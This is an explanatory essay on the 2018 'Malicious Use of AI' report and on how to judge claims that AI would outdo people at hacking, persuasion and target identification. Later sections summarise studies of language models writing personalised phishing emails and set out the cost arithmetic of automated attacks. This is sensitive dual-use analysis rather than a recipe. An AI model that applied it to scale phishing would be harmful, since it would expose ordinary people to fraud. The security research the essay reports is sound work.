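# Why AI was expected to surpass people at hacking, persuasion and target identification, and how to judge such claims

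## The 2018 claim and what it says

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people use their intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or finding a mistake in a computer program. Some of those tasks are also steps in a crime, a spying operation or a military strike. Researchers use the term "malicious use" for the deliberate use of AI to harm the security of a person, a group or a society. The term excludes accidents, in which a system does harm that nobody wanted.

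Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018 and described it as the first broad survey of the subject. They came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the AI developer OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for a New American Security and nine other institutions. According to an online summary of the paper, hundreds of news outlets covered it.

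The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, which Miles Brundage of the Oxford institute and Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre chaired. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bad actors and AI*, the organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, and asked them about topics including automated hacking, targeted propaganda and autonomous weapons. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who attended. Not all participants endorsed the result, and the co-authors disagreed on a good deal. The report is organised expert judgement, and its co-authors ran no experiments and put no probabilities on their predictions.

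Brundage and colleagues also considered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by early 2023. They covered only cases in which a person or organisation uses or subverts an AI system to undermine someone else's security. This excluded mass unemployment and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast.

The publicity was less precise about dates than the report. The University of Cambridge's launch page, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave the timeframe as the coming decade, and co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh referred there to the next five to ten years. Anyone who scores the predictions has to choose between these horizons, and the report supports only the five-year one.

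The best-known wording also comes from the publicity. It is from a statement Brundage issued with the launch, quoted as such in Gizmodo's *New Report on AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*. Brundage said that AI systems often go well past human performance once they have reached it, so people had to think about "superhuman hacking, surveillance, persuasion, and physical target identification", as well as abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour". The headline on the University of Cambridge page attributes the first of these phrases to the report, but it does not appear there. The closest passage in the report is a remark in the introduction about criminals who train machines to hack or deceive victims "at human or superhuman levels of performance".

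### The tasks and the machines

Hacking here means making a computer system do something its owner has not allowed. A hacker looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and then needs an exploit, which is a working way to use that flaw. The hacker must then get from the first machine to whatever is worth reaching, preferably before the defenders notice. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities, to repair them first, so an AI system that is good at finding them helps both sides. Brundage and colleagues call AI "dual-use" for this reason.

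Persuasion means changing what people believe or do. The 2018 report covers both propaganda tailored to the individual reader and social engineering, the hacker's term for tricking a person into handing over money, information or access. A campaign that shifts opinion on a tax by a few points and an email that gets one accountant to click a link both count as persuasion, but we learn little about the email by testing the campaign.

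Target identification is finding or recognising the person, object, place or system that an attacker aims at. Brundage's statement concerns physical targets, and the starkest example in the report is a swarm of drones that use facial recognition to kill particular members of a crowd. But Brundage and colleagues also describe software that picks out victims of cybercrime by their estimated wealth and willingness to pay, and network analysis that finds the leaders of a dissident group. Recognising a target is a different skill from choosing one, and a system that reliably recognises a face may be no use for deciding whose face to look for. Surveillance, which the statement lists separately, supplies much of the data for both.

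Most of the systems that impressed people in 2018 did one job each, such as labelling photographs, playing Go or imitating a voice. Many of the systems that researchers now test are language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They write by making that prediction repeatedly. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure the length and cost of their work in tokens. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using software tools such as a web browser and feeding the result of each step into the next. A model can draft a persuasive letter without tools, but a hacking exercise that takes two hundred steps needs an agent.

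### Two claims about AI systems

The report lists several properties of AI that matter for security. Two of them concern how AI compares with people, and readers easily confuse the two.

One claim Brundage and colleagues made in 2018 is that AI systems can exceed human capabilities, meaning that a system may do a given task better than any human could. They cited chess and Go as examples, and saw "no principled reason" why human performance should be the limit in many other tasks.

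The other is that AI systems are commonly "efficient and scalable". A system is efficient if, once trained and deployed, it can complete a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could. It is scalable if more computing power, or more copies of the system, would let it complete many more instances of the task. In the paper's example, once a developer has built and trained a facial recognition system, its users can run it on many camera feeds for much less than they would pay human analysts to watch them. A footnote limits "efficient" to the performance of trained systems, because in 2018 people still needed far less data and time than machines to become good at most tasks.

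Neither definition depends on how well a system performs compared with a person. A face recogniser that makes more mistakes than a trained analyst is still efficient and scalable if it can watch ten thousand cameras overnight for the price of the electricity. Conversely, a system might beat every human expert but need so much computing power per attempt that hiring the experts would be cheaper. A machine's victory over a champion is therefore evidence that AI can surpass people, but not that it is efficient or scalable. A fall in the price of running a mediocre system is relevant only to efficiency and scalability.

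### How the report gets from properties to threats

From these properties, together with a few others, the report derives three effects on what it calls the threat landscape.

**Existing threats expand.** If a system is efficient and its software spreads easily, more people can carry out a given kind of attack. If it is scalable, those who could already carry out the attack can do so more often. Once attacks take fewer resources and happen more often, targets that were not worth the trouble become worthwhile. The report's example is spear phishing, a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. The most advanced spear phishing takes skilled labour, because somebody has to pick a valuable target, study that person's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. If part of that work is automated, the attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. The report also gives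 a psychological reason. AI can put distance between attackers and victims and make attackers harder to trace, and people who feel safe and detached may be more willing to attack.

This argument holds even for a system below human level, as long as it is good enough to be worth running and cheap to run again. *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, a summary from OpenAI, one of the institutions behind the report, begins its account of the danger with the same point, the lower cost of existing attacks.

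**New threats appear.** Some attacks become possible because AI exceeds human capabilities. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, but speech synthesis systems were already beginning to do so in 2017. No team of people could choose the flight path of every drone in a large swarm. Not all of the report's examples involve exceeding human abilities, though. One is malicious software inside a computer with no connection to the outside world, where nobody can send it instructions. Its advantage over a person is its location rather than greater skill. New threats also come from weaknesses in AI itself. A few altered pixels can make a system misread a stop sign that any driver would recognise, and if a thousand vehicles run the same software, one trick may work on all of them.

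**The typical character of threats changes.** Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Attackers have usually had to choose between a crude attack on many people and a careful one on a few. The first two expectations rest on AI easing this trade-off by doing the careful work at scale. Superhuman ability would make attacks more effective still, but even here the argument depends mostly on efficiency and scalability. Finer targeting follows from using that efficiency and scale to find and analyse targets.

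The argument as a whole therefore depends less on superhuman performance than Brundage's statement might suggest. If AI never beat the best human hackers or propagandists, the second effect would be smaller, but the first would be almost unchanged.

### What the report did not promise

All three effects are predicted only "absent the development of adequate defenses". This is a large condition because defenders can use the same automation, and spam filters and malware detection already used it in 2018. The condition also makes the prediction harder to test, because if attacks had not grown by 2023, the forecast might have been wrong or the defences might have been good.

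The group also cautioned that readers should not necessarily expect significant near-term progress on any given task. They gave the example of robotics, much of which had changed far less than image recognition over the previous decade. They also noted a selection effect, in that the tasks on which AI had advanced fastest were often popular with researchers because they were tractable to begin with. On hacking, they wrote that AI tools might eventually do much better than humans, "though perhaps not for some time". The best autonomous hacking system of 2016, which won a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had done poorly against human experts.

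The report also includes scenarios, which journalists liked. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry to kill the finance minister. In another, software matches an advertisement for model trains to a security administrator's hobby, and the administrator opens an infected brochure. The report presents these as illustrations and states that they are not "definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, and others might be possible but never happen. It would be as wrong to mark the report down because the robot attack hasn't happened as to credit it for every later crime that resembles one of its scenarios.

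### Why "human level" needs three more words

To illustrate the speed of progress, Brundage and colleagues cited ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The best systems had gone from labelling about 70% of images correctly to 98%, "better than the human benchmark of 95%". The 95% figure matches one person's score, although "human benchmark" sounds like a measure of people in general.

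The score comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the annual contest built on the collection. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among five guesses. One trained annotator got 5.1% of the images wrong, and a second got 12.0% wrong. Google's GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, got 6.7% wrong. Whether it surpassed human level therefore depends on which annotator is the benchmark, since it did worse than the first and much better than the second.

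*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) notes that the better annotator had practised on similar images beforehand and used a special interface that showed thirteen sample pictures beside the name of each category. Somebody without that practice and interface would presumably have done worse. The same paper introduced a system with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result to beat the 5.1%, but said this did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

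Whether machines outperform people also depends on the task. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compared newer systems with the best human labeller from an earlier study, this time accepting several correct labels for one picture. That person scored 97.4% overall, and the machines did better. But the person scored 95.4% on organisms and 99.0% on objects, and was still slightly ahead of the machines on objects. People find it harder to tell apart 120 kinds of dog than to recognise a letter opener.

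This kind of unevenness has continued beyond ImageNet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". In February 2026, these systems could answer expert-level science questions but could still miscount the objects in a picture.

"Human level" therefore means nothing until someone names the task, the people and the conditions. Researchers disagree about which people to choose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. That is a sensible comparison for everyday reasoning but a poor one for breaking into a computer network, which most of these adults cannot do. Many studies use whoever is easy to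 recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists this practice among the reasons headlines about AI and people contradict each other.

Whether AI appears to surpass people at hacking, persuasion or target identification usually depends on which people it is compared with. A system that writes better political messages than the average volunteer is not necessarily superhuman. "Superhuman" should mean that it did better than the best people who took the same test, who might be professional campaigners for persuasion and winners of international contests for hacking. "Sub-human" means worse on each attempt than a competent person doing the same job, though such a system can still make a great many attempts.

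## Why human performance was not expected to be the limit

Brundage and colleagues gave their reasons for expecting machines to overtake people in a few paragraphs of background and a footnote. Other writers, before and after them, filled in parts of the case. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. In chess, Go and image recognition, AI systems reached human level and then kept improving.
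2. Nothing in principle makes the best human performance the best possible performance.
3. Machines have advantages over people in speed, memory, copying and practice.
4. The methods that worked on games and photographs are general enough to work on security tasks.

If all four premises hold, AI should at some point exceed people at hacking, persuasion and target identification. None of the premises includes a date. Only the last is about security, so a reader can accept the claims about chess and still doubt the conclusion.

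### Chess, Go and photographs

Chess was the 2018 report's example of a task in which machines first matched people and then surpassed the best of them, and it has the longest record. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how a game between them will go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, uses these ratings to estimate when programs surpassed the best human players. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating as of 2020 was 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, probably played at about 800, though the sources for early programs are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not settle which player is stronger overall. AI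 Impacts chose 2006 as the date, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902. By this estimate, computers took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play.

Chess programs kept improving, and by July 2020 the best one had a rating of 3558, which was 676 points above the best human rating. Under the Elo formula, a player rated D points higher than an opponent is expected to score a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the game points, so a lead of 676 gives about 98%. That figure is approximate, because people and programs earn their ratings in different pools of opponents.

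*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs had passed human beginners by 1987. Thirty years later, in May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A new version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. It would therefore be the favourite against Ke even if the May version beat him in only slightly more than one game in nine.

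The 2018 report's human benchmark for image recognition was one practised annotator's score of 95%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a lower benchmark from five untrained people, some of them friends of the project's staff, who scored between 74% and 89%. A program passed their median of 81% in 2012, three years before another passed the practised annotator.

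Tasks also differ in how far a machine can surpass people. The technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2018) published a simple model of what happens when a machine's error rate falls below the human one. Suppose a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, people make errors at a constant rate h, and the machine makes them at a rate e. Replacing the person with the machine then adds (R − W)(h − e) to the value of each decision, which can never exceed (R − W)h. If e falls exponentially, most of the gain comes soon after the machine overtakes people. On ImageNet, where h was about 5%, a machine that scored 98% had already achieved three-fifths of the possible gain. Chess, by contrast, has no known maximum level of play. A "superhuman" system may therefore be far better than the best person or only two or three percentage points ahead. The model ignores costs, so in it a machine slightly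 worse than a person adds no value, however cheap it is to run.

These three tasks are not a fair sample. Brundage and colleagues admitted one selection effect, and people who write about AI add another by remembering the successes. A list of tasks drawn up in advance would probably have included some robotics, where progress had been slower.

This objection weakens predictions of speed more than the claim about limits. A single game is enough to show that the best human performance is not always the best possible, whatever drew researchers to that game. But chess doesn't show how often machines will surpass people, or how soon. It has exact rules and had decades of attention from programmers, and machines still took half a century to surpass the best players. For the general claim, the 2018 report could cite only a survey of opinion, in which nearly all the AI researchers expected machines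 to eventually exceed people at every task on the list.

### Whether tasks have ceilings of their own

Brundage and colleagues extended their "no principled reason" remark to fields where the best human performance had long been stable. A stable record may mean that nobody can do the task better, or only that people have stopped improving. People had played chess for centuries before they had programs to learn from, yet AI Impacts thinks the human record rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without them. If so, the best play before programs was not the limit even for people. The human limit on ImageNet is unknown because hardly anyone practises labelling photographs.

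The premise does not establish that there is much room above the best people, though, and for some tasks there may be very little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argued that games give misleading intuitions, because chess exposes a human weakness, slow calculation, that matters little in most work. They thought many other areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the world and which no amount of skill removes. They thought people are already close to that limit in forecasting geopolitical events and in persuading people to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, particularly people working in teams.

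Because of the condition about self-interest, a machine could be far better than any person at shifting answers on a questionnaire without refuting the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that subjects in tests of persuasion often had nothing to lose. In one set of tests that they discuss, some subjects only reported whether they believed a claim, while others stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that their prediction was imprecise, since it was unclear how much slack to allow for minor human limitations such as limited patience. A machine does not get tired of a conversation, so if an advantage in patience does not count against the prediction, the prediction becomes much harder to refute.

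*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, offers protein structure prediction and theorem proving as counterexamples. Neither is a contest of speed, and people were not near an irreducible limit in either. The reply puts accuracy in predicting protein structures at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold and about 90% with it, and notes that AI systems have found new proofs for problems on which people had spent years. It describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. More broadly, it argues that people cannot easily tell, from their own level of understanding, how much of the remaining error is chance.

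In *When does dough become a bagel?*, five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one leading system made on ImageNet. In 298 cases they judged the system's answer correct or arguable, or found fault with the original label. One picture showed a yellow car that the system had labelled a taxi, though nothing obvious marked it as one. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was, and found that taxis there were the same model with the same design of number plate. The picture contained enough information to support the label, but a quick human check would have missed it. The system still had room to improve, since the reviewers classed about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes as obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories.

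The limit on target identification is the information that cameras and other sources record. If a face covers only a few pixels, no system can recover features that the image lacks, although it might identify the person from clothing, location or other footage. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real recordings, and beyond that point a better imitation would be no more convincing to a human listener. The limit on persuasion is the listener's willingness to change. People are presumably much less willing to change what they do with their life savings than to change their opinion on an unfamiliar tax.

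Real programs have flaws, and anyone who can read more code with more care should find more of them. Superhuman skill would be useless against a perfect program, which would have no flaws to exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor placed people near the limit in two areas, and hacking isn't one of them.

### Speed, memory, copying and practice

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages that could help digital minds surpass human performance. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory. A program's owner can make exact copies until the hardware is full, and a billion copies could synchronise their records so that each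 had everything any of them had learned in the past hour. Elsewhere Bostrom suggests that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, may matter more than speed or memory.

Bostrom argued that seeing, using language and understanding other people feel easy because the brain has dedicated machinery for them, while programming depends on clumsy general-purpose thinking. If that is right, machines should be able to surpass people by a wider margin in hacking than in persuasion or recognising faces, which both draw on that dedicated machinery.

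Bostrom's book also names hacking and social manipulation among six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that could beat every human hacker individually would be superhuman but might still fall well short of this standard. In Bostrom's argument, a system with strong skills in AI research might build its own social skills, so persuasion need not be easy for machines to learn directly.

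The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. His objection is about whether greater ability would bring control over the world, and it gives no reason to think that ability stops at the human level.

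*What will GPT 2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) estimated the size of some of these advantages for a hypothetical language model of 2030. Jacob Steinhardt expected the model to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics. He took the speed of human thought to be 380 words a minute, and his median estimate was that the model would work five times as fast. His 50% range was from half the human speed to twenty times it. Steinhardt was one of the 26 co-authors of the 2018 report, so the essay's agreement with it is not independent support.

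The estimate for copies starts from the computation used in training, because an organisation that has trained a model still has the computers afterwards. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and generating one token with it takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The computation used in training could therefore generate roughly 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, or about 3,400 years of work at a human pace of 500 tokens a minute. Steinhardt projected computing budgets and supplies of data forward and estimated 1.8 million years of work for the 2030 model, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. He warned against picturing a sped-up human, since the system would fail at some tasks that people find easy.

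Steinhardt argued that a model could search large bodies of code for flaws more thoroughly than people do. It could also practise hacking on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and run, before it had any contact with outside systems. His argument about manipulation rested on practice alone. Con artists become skilled by practising on hundreds of people. A model talking with a million users at once would gather a million hours (114 years) of experience in one hour, and its copies could share what they learned.

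That arithmetic measures how much a system is exposed to, not how much it learns. People learn most tasks from less data than machines need, so a con artist may well learn more from an hour of conversation than a model does. The con artist also finds out whether the victim paid, while a chatbot's developer has the transcript but usually no record of what the user did or believed a month later. The argument is more convincing for hacking, where the system can get immediate feedback on whether an attempt worked.

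The security specialist Bruce Schneier made a broader case in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He expected AI systems to find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems at "unprecedented speed, scale, and scope". Producing more output may also help a persuader, and researchers have since measured how much.

### From games to security work

Brundage and colleagues described the methods behind the successes in games and images as "often quite general purpose", and wrote that it would be no surprise if AI soon became competent at more security tasks. One of their fictional scenarios shows how a method from Go might carry over to fuzzing, which security researchers already used to find flaws by running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for misbehaviour. In the scenario, neural networks pick out "interesting" states of the program, much as AlphaGo's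 networks picked out interesting positions in Go. Both searches are too large to complete, so the networks are used to choose where to look next. It is much harder to identify an equivalent of the Go board in persuasion.

The footnote gives a rough guide to which tasks suit AI. A task is promising if an exact mathematical model or simulation of it exists, if signals of progress come quickly, if there is plenty of data on people doing it successfully, or if it does not need a broad understanding of the world, or "common sense". Go has all four features. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was notoriously difficult for AI, which began to make progress partly when researchers supplied features the game had lacked, by adding extra rewards along the way or providing a handful of human demonstrations.

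The three security tasks come out unevenly:

| Feature | Hacking | Persuasion | Target identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | Yes for software that the attacker can run; no for a live network with people defending it | No | Partial: developers can generate images, but not every real scene |
| Quick signals of progress | Yes for a single exploit, which works or fails | Clicks come quickly, changes of belief slowly | Yes for recognition; late or never for choosing a target |
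| Plentiful human examples | Many known flaws, fewer full records of break-ins | Endless persuasive writing, little record of whom it persuaded | Many labelled photographs, few records of well-chosen targets |
| Little need for common sense | Often, within one program | No | Yes for most recognition; no for choosing |

On this reckoning, recognition fits the list best, followed by finding flaws in software. Persuasion and deciding whom or what to target fit it poorly. Bostrom's point about the brain suggests a slightly different order, since people are built to recognise faces and not to read code, but hacking ranks ahead of persuasion in both.

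The list is a loose guide, because its conditions are joined by "or" and have no weights, so a task might meet one and fail the rest. The condition about common sense is also dated, because language models learn a good deal of general knowledge from text. GPT-4 scored 86% on a broad set of exams, including law and medicine, and Steinhardt judged in 2023 that its knowledge was probably broader than any living person's.

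A later rule concentrates on feedback. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the answers. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is;
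- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the score follows the quality of the answer closely;
- the checker can rank answers as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

A working exploit usually meets at least the first four conditions, and so does matching a face to a known identity. Persuasion does not, because surveying people to see whether they have changed their minds takes time and many participants, and the answers are noisy. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to check. But the evidence for the rule has the same selection problem as the evidence from games. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the tests researchers have proposed and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions, but also that a test that failed them would struggle to become popular.

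The remaining objection is that games have a clear score and security work often does not. Steinhardt answered that, in hacking, a model could reliably inspect a given target for a given type of flaw, and success is easy to check. He expected the need to interact with the target system to slow this down somewhat, but not to be a serious bottleneck. His answer is persuasive for finding and testing flaws, but less so for a whole operation, in which an intruder must also decide what is worth taking and avoid notice while defenders can change the system. Even with a clear score, the program that won the 2016 contest between hacking programs did poorly against human experts. In a real network, an intruder who has not been removed after a month may have gone undetected, or the defenders may be watching to see what the intruder does next. Training that counts both cases as success will reward intrusions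 that were detected.

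## How systems worse than people can still change security

The first effect Brundage and colleagues predicted, the expansion of existing threats, does not require AI to surpass people. Their reasoning draws on earlier economic research into why internet criminals attack so few of the people they could.

### Crude attacks on many people, careful attacks on a few

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, and many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, published that year by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, offered an explanation. Brundage and colleagues cite it for the trade-off between the scale of attacks and their effectiveness. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, which take almost the same effort however many people they reach, from non-scalable, or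 targeted, attacks, which take some effort for every victim.

Phishing can be scalable or non-scalable. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) defines an attack as scalable when C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to N. Generic phishing, which sends everyone the same fraudulent message, is scalable. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's news report on a talk by Herley, notes that an attacker with the infrastructure in place pays hardly any more to send ten million emails than five million. Such a campaign can make money even if almost everyone ignores it. Spear phishing persuades a larger share of its recipients, but it is non-scalable because somebody has to research each of them.

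Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims worth much more than average, and there are not many of those. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

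On this account, many careless people were safe because attacking them did not pay. Software that can find the dog's name for a few cents removes some of that protection. Automated tailored phishing is still non-scalable in Herley's sense, because each further target costs another few cents, but it is scalable in the 2018 report's sense, which requires only that more computing power produce more attacks. Herley's distinction concerns how costs grow with the number of targets, but the size of the cost per target had protected most people, and automation can greatly reduce that cost.

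### How well machines tailor phishing

*Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (2016), by Seymour and Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, described an early test on Twitter. Their program chose users, found a topic they often posted about and sent each of them a tweet containing a link. Its neural network took five and a half days to train on a rented computer that cost 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in all. The tweets had bad grammar, but Twitter users were used to that.

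In a pilot with 90 users, between 30% and 66% clicked the link within two days. The range is wide because only 27 clicks could be traced to Twitter's own links, and bots may have made some of the others. For comparison, the paper cites rates of 5% to 14% for mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing by hand. Seymour and Tully also held a two-hour contest in which a person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks, while the program reached 819 and got 275. The program's click rate was also higher, at about 34% against 25%. But the person pasted messages under different hashtags instead of writing a new one for each target, so the contest is better evidence of the program's speed than of its skill at tailoring messages.

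Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) gave the human writer a fairer chance in a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training, and found public information about 4,010 of them. For most of these, small language models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised the information and wrote a personal email. For 100 others, chosen at random, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same in seven minutes per person. Everybody else got a generic email, written by either a person or a model.

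The generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, with click rates of 4.1% and 3.7%. Personal emails had a click rate of 10.0% when the models wrote them and 24.2% when the researcher did. The models were clearly worse than the researcher at writing personal emails, but the researcher needed almost 12 hours to write 100. The models took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, so in the same time they could have written more than 900 and, at the same click rate, received over 90 clicks, compared with the researcher's 24. Searching and computing for all 4,010 people cost about $120, or $0.03 per person.

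Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, found no gap between machine and expert. They divided 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups. In the group sent ordinary spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that people had checked and sometimes corrected. Each group had only about 25 people, so the result is consistent with a true difference of 20 points between machine and expert in either direction. The comparison also favoured the machine, because its emails drew on each person's projects and interests, while the experts' email was tailored only to the recipient's type of work or study. On the other hand, the study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model than the small ones at the German university.

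The study by Czybik and colleagues is better evidence on how machines compare with a careful human writer, because it was larger and both sides had the same information. It does not show what stronger models could do. The two studies' click rates cannot be compared directly, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, while Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive what they thought were marketing emails.

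More personal detail did not always help. At the university, the people with the most public information about them clicked on the models' emails about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely and kept fewer specific facts. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails with four levels of detail about their jobs and colleagues. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Wrong, vague or out-of-place details made people suspicious. These workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the survey is more useful for the reasons they gave than for predicting clicks.

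### When a target is worth attacking

A little algebra shows why a worse system can matter more than a better one. Let p be the chance that an attack on one target succeeds, V what success is worth to the attacker, and c the cost of the attempt. The expected return per target is

pV − c,

and the target is worth attacking when V is greater than c/p. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, c/p is also the average amount an attacker spends for each success.

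Suppose a skilled person spends $40 worth of time on each target and succeeds 10% of the time, while a machine costs $0.20 per target and succeeds 4% of the time. The person needs targets worth more than $40/0.10 = $400 to make a profit, while the machine needs targets worth more than $0.20/0.04 = $5. The machine succeeds less than half as often, yet it can profitably attack everyone worth between $5 and $400, on whom the person would lose money. If the number of people worth more than V were proportional to 1/V, the machine would have 80 times as many profitable targets.

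In this example, an attacker who had both the person and the machine would still use the person for targets worth more than about $663, and the machine for the rest. The expected returns are equal at that value, and above it the person's better odds justify the extra cost. For a target worth $1,000, the expected return is $60 for the person and $39.80 for the machine.

The university experiment shows the same pattern with measured click rates. At the average US wage in January 2024, $34.55 an hour, the researcher's seven minutes would cost about $4. Each click would then cost about $17 with the researcher and about $0.30 with the models. Writing alone can cost even less. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one personalised email at $0.002 to $0.004.

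An attacker profits only if a click leads to a payment. Heiding and colleagues therefore modeled profit using the chance of a click multiplied by the chance that it leads to a payment. They knew of no credible estimate for the second number, so they used the median from legitimate online marketing, 2.35%. They assumed that a successful attack was worth $136, and that an email took an expert 30 minutes and the automated system one minute of human time. At the US wage, a successful attack must be worth about $1,360 for the expert to break even, and about $50 for the automated system. An attack worth $136 is therefore profitable only when it is automated.

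Full automation was also more profitable than automation with human checks. The checks raised the click rate from 54% to 56%, a difference too small to be meaningful with groups of this size, but increased the human time per email from one minute to more than four. Heiding and colleagues made an exception for attacks on a single important target, such as the chairman of a presidential campaign, where the attacker isn't after money and extra care may be worthwhile.

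Automation also has a fixed cost. They estimated that developing their system took 260 hours, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. Valuing the attacker's time at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, they calculated that the tool would break even after 9,878 targets. At the lowest of their three assumed conversion rates, with 0.6% of clicks leading to money, it would take 45,860 targets. These numbers are sensitive to the conversion rate, which nobody has measured for crime, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

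### Many cheap attempts

A cheap system can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

(1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, it is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. In the invented example above, at least one of the machine's three attempts would succeed 11.5% of the time, more often than the person's single attempt, and the three would cost $0.60 instead of $40.

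This holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed against half of all targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate for a first attempt is still 30%, but repeated attempts will never succeed against more than half of the targets.

| Attempts per target | Every target yields at 30% | Half yield at 60%, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
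| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

A single average cannot distinguish the two cases, so a tester has to repeat the attempts and record which targets fall, not only how many. When targets differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula always overstates what repeated attempts will achieve, because the easy targets fall early and leave the hard ones for later attempts.

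Attempts can also affect one another. A criminal who wants to get into a company may need only one employee to click. At the 10% click rate from the university experiment, emailing 30 employees would produce at least one click about 96% of the time if each employee decided independently. But if one employee reports the message, the company may warn the other 29 or block the sender, which makes the remaining emails less likely to succeed.

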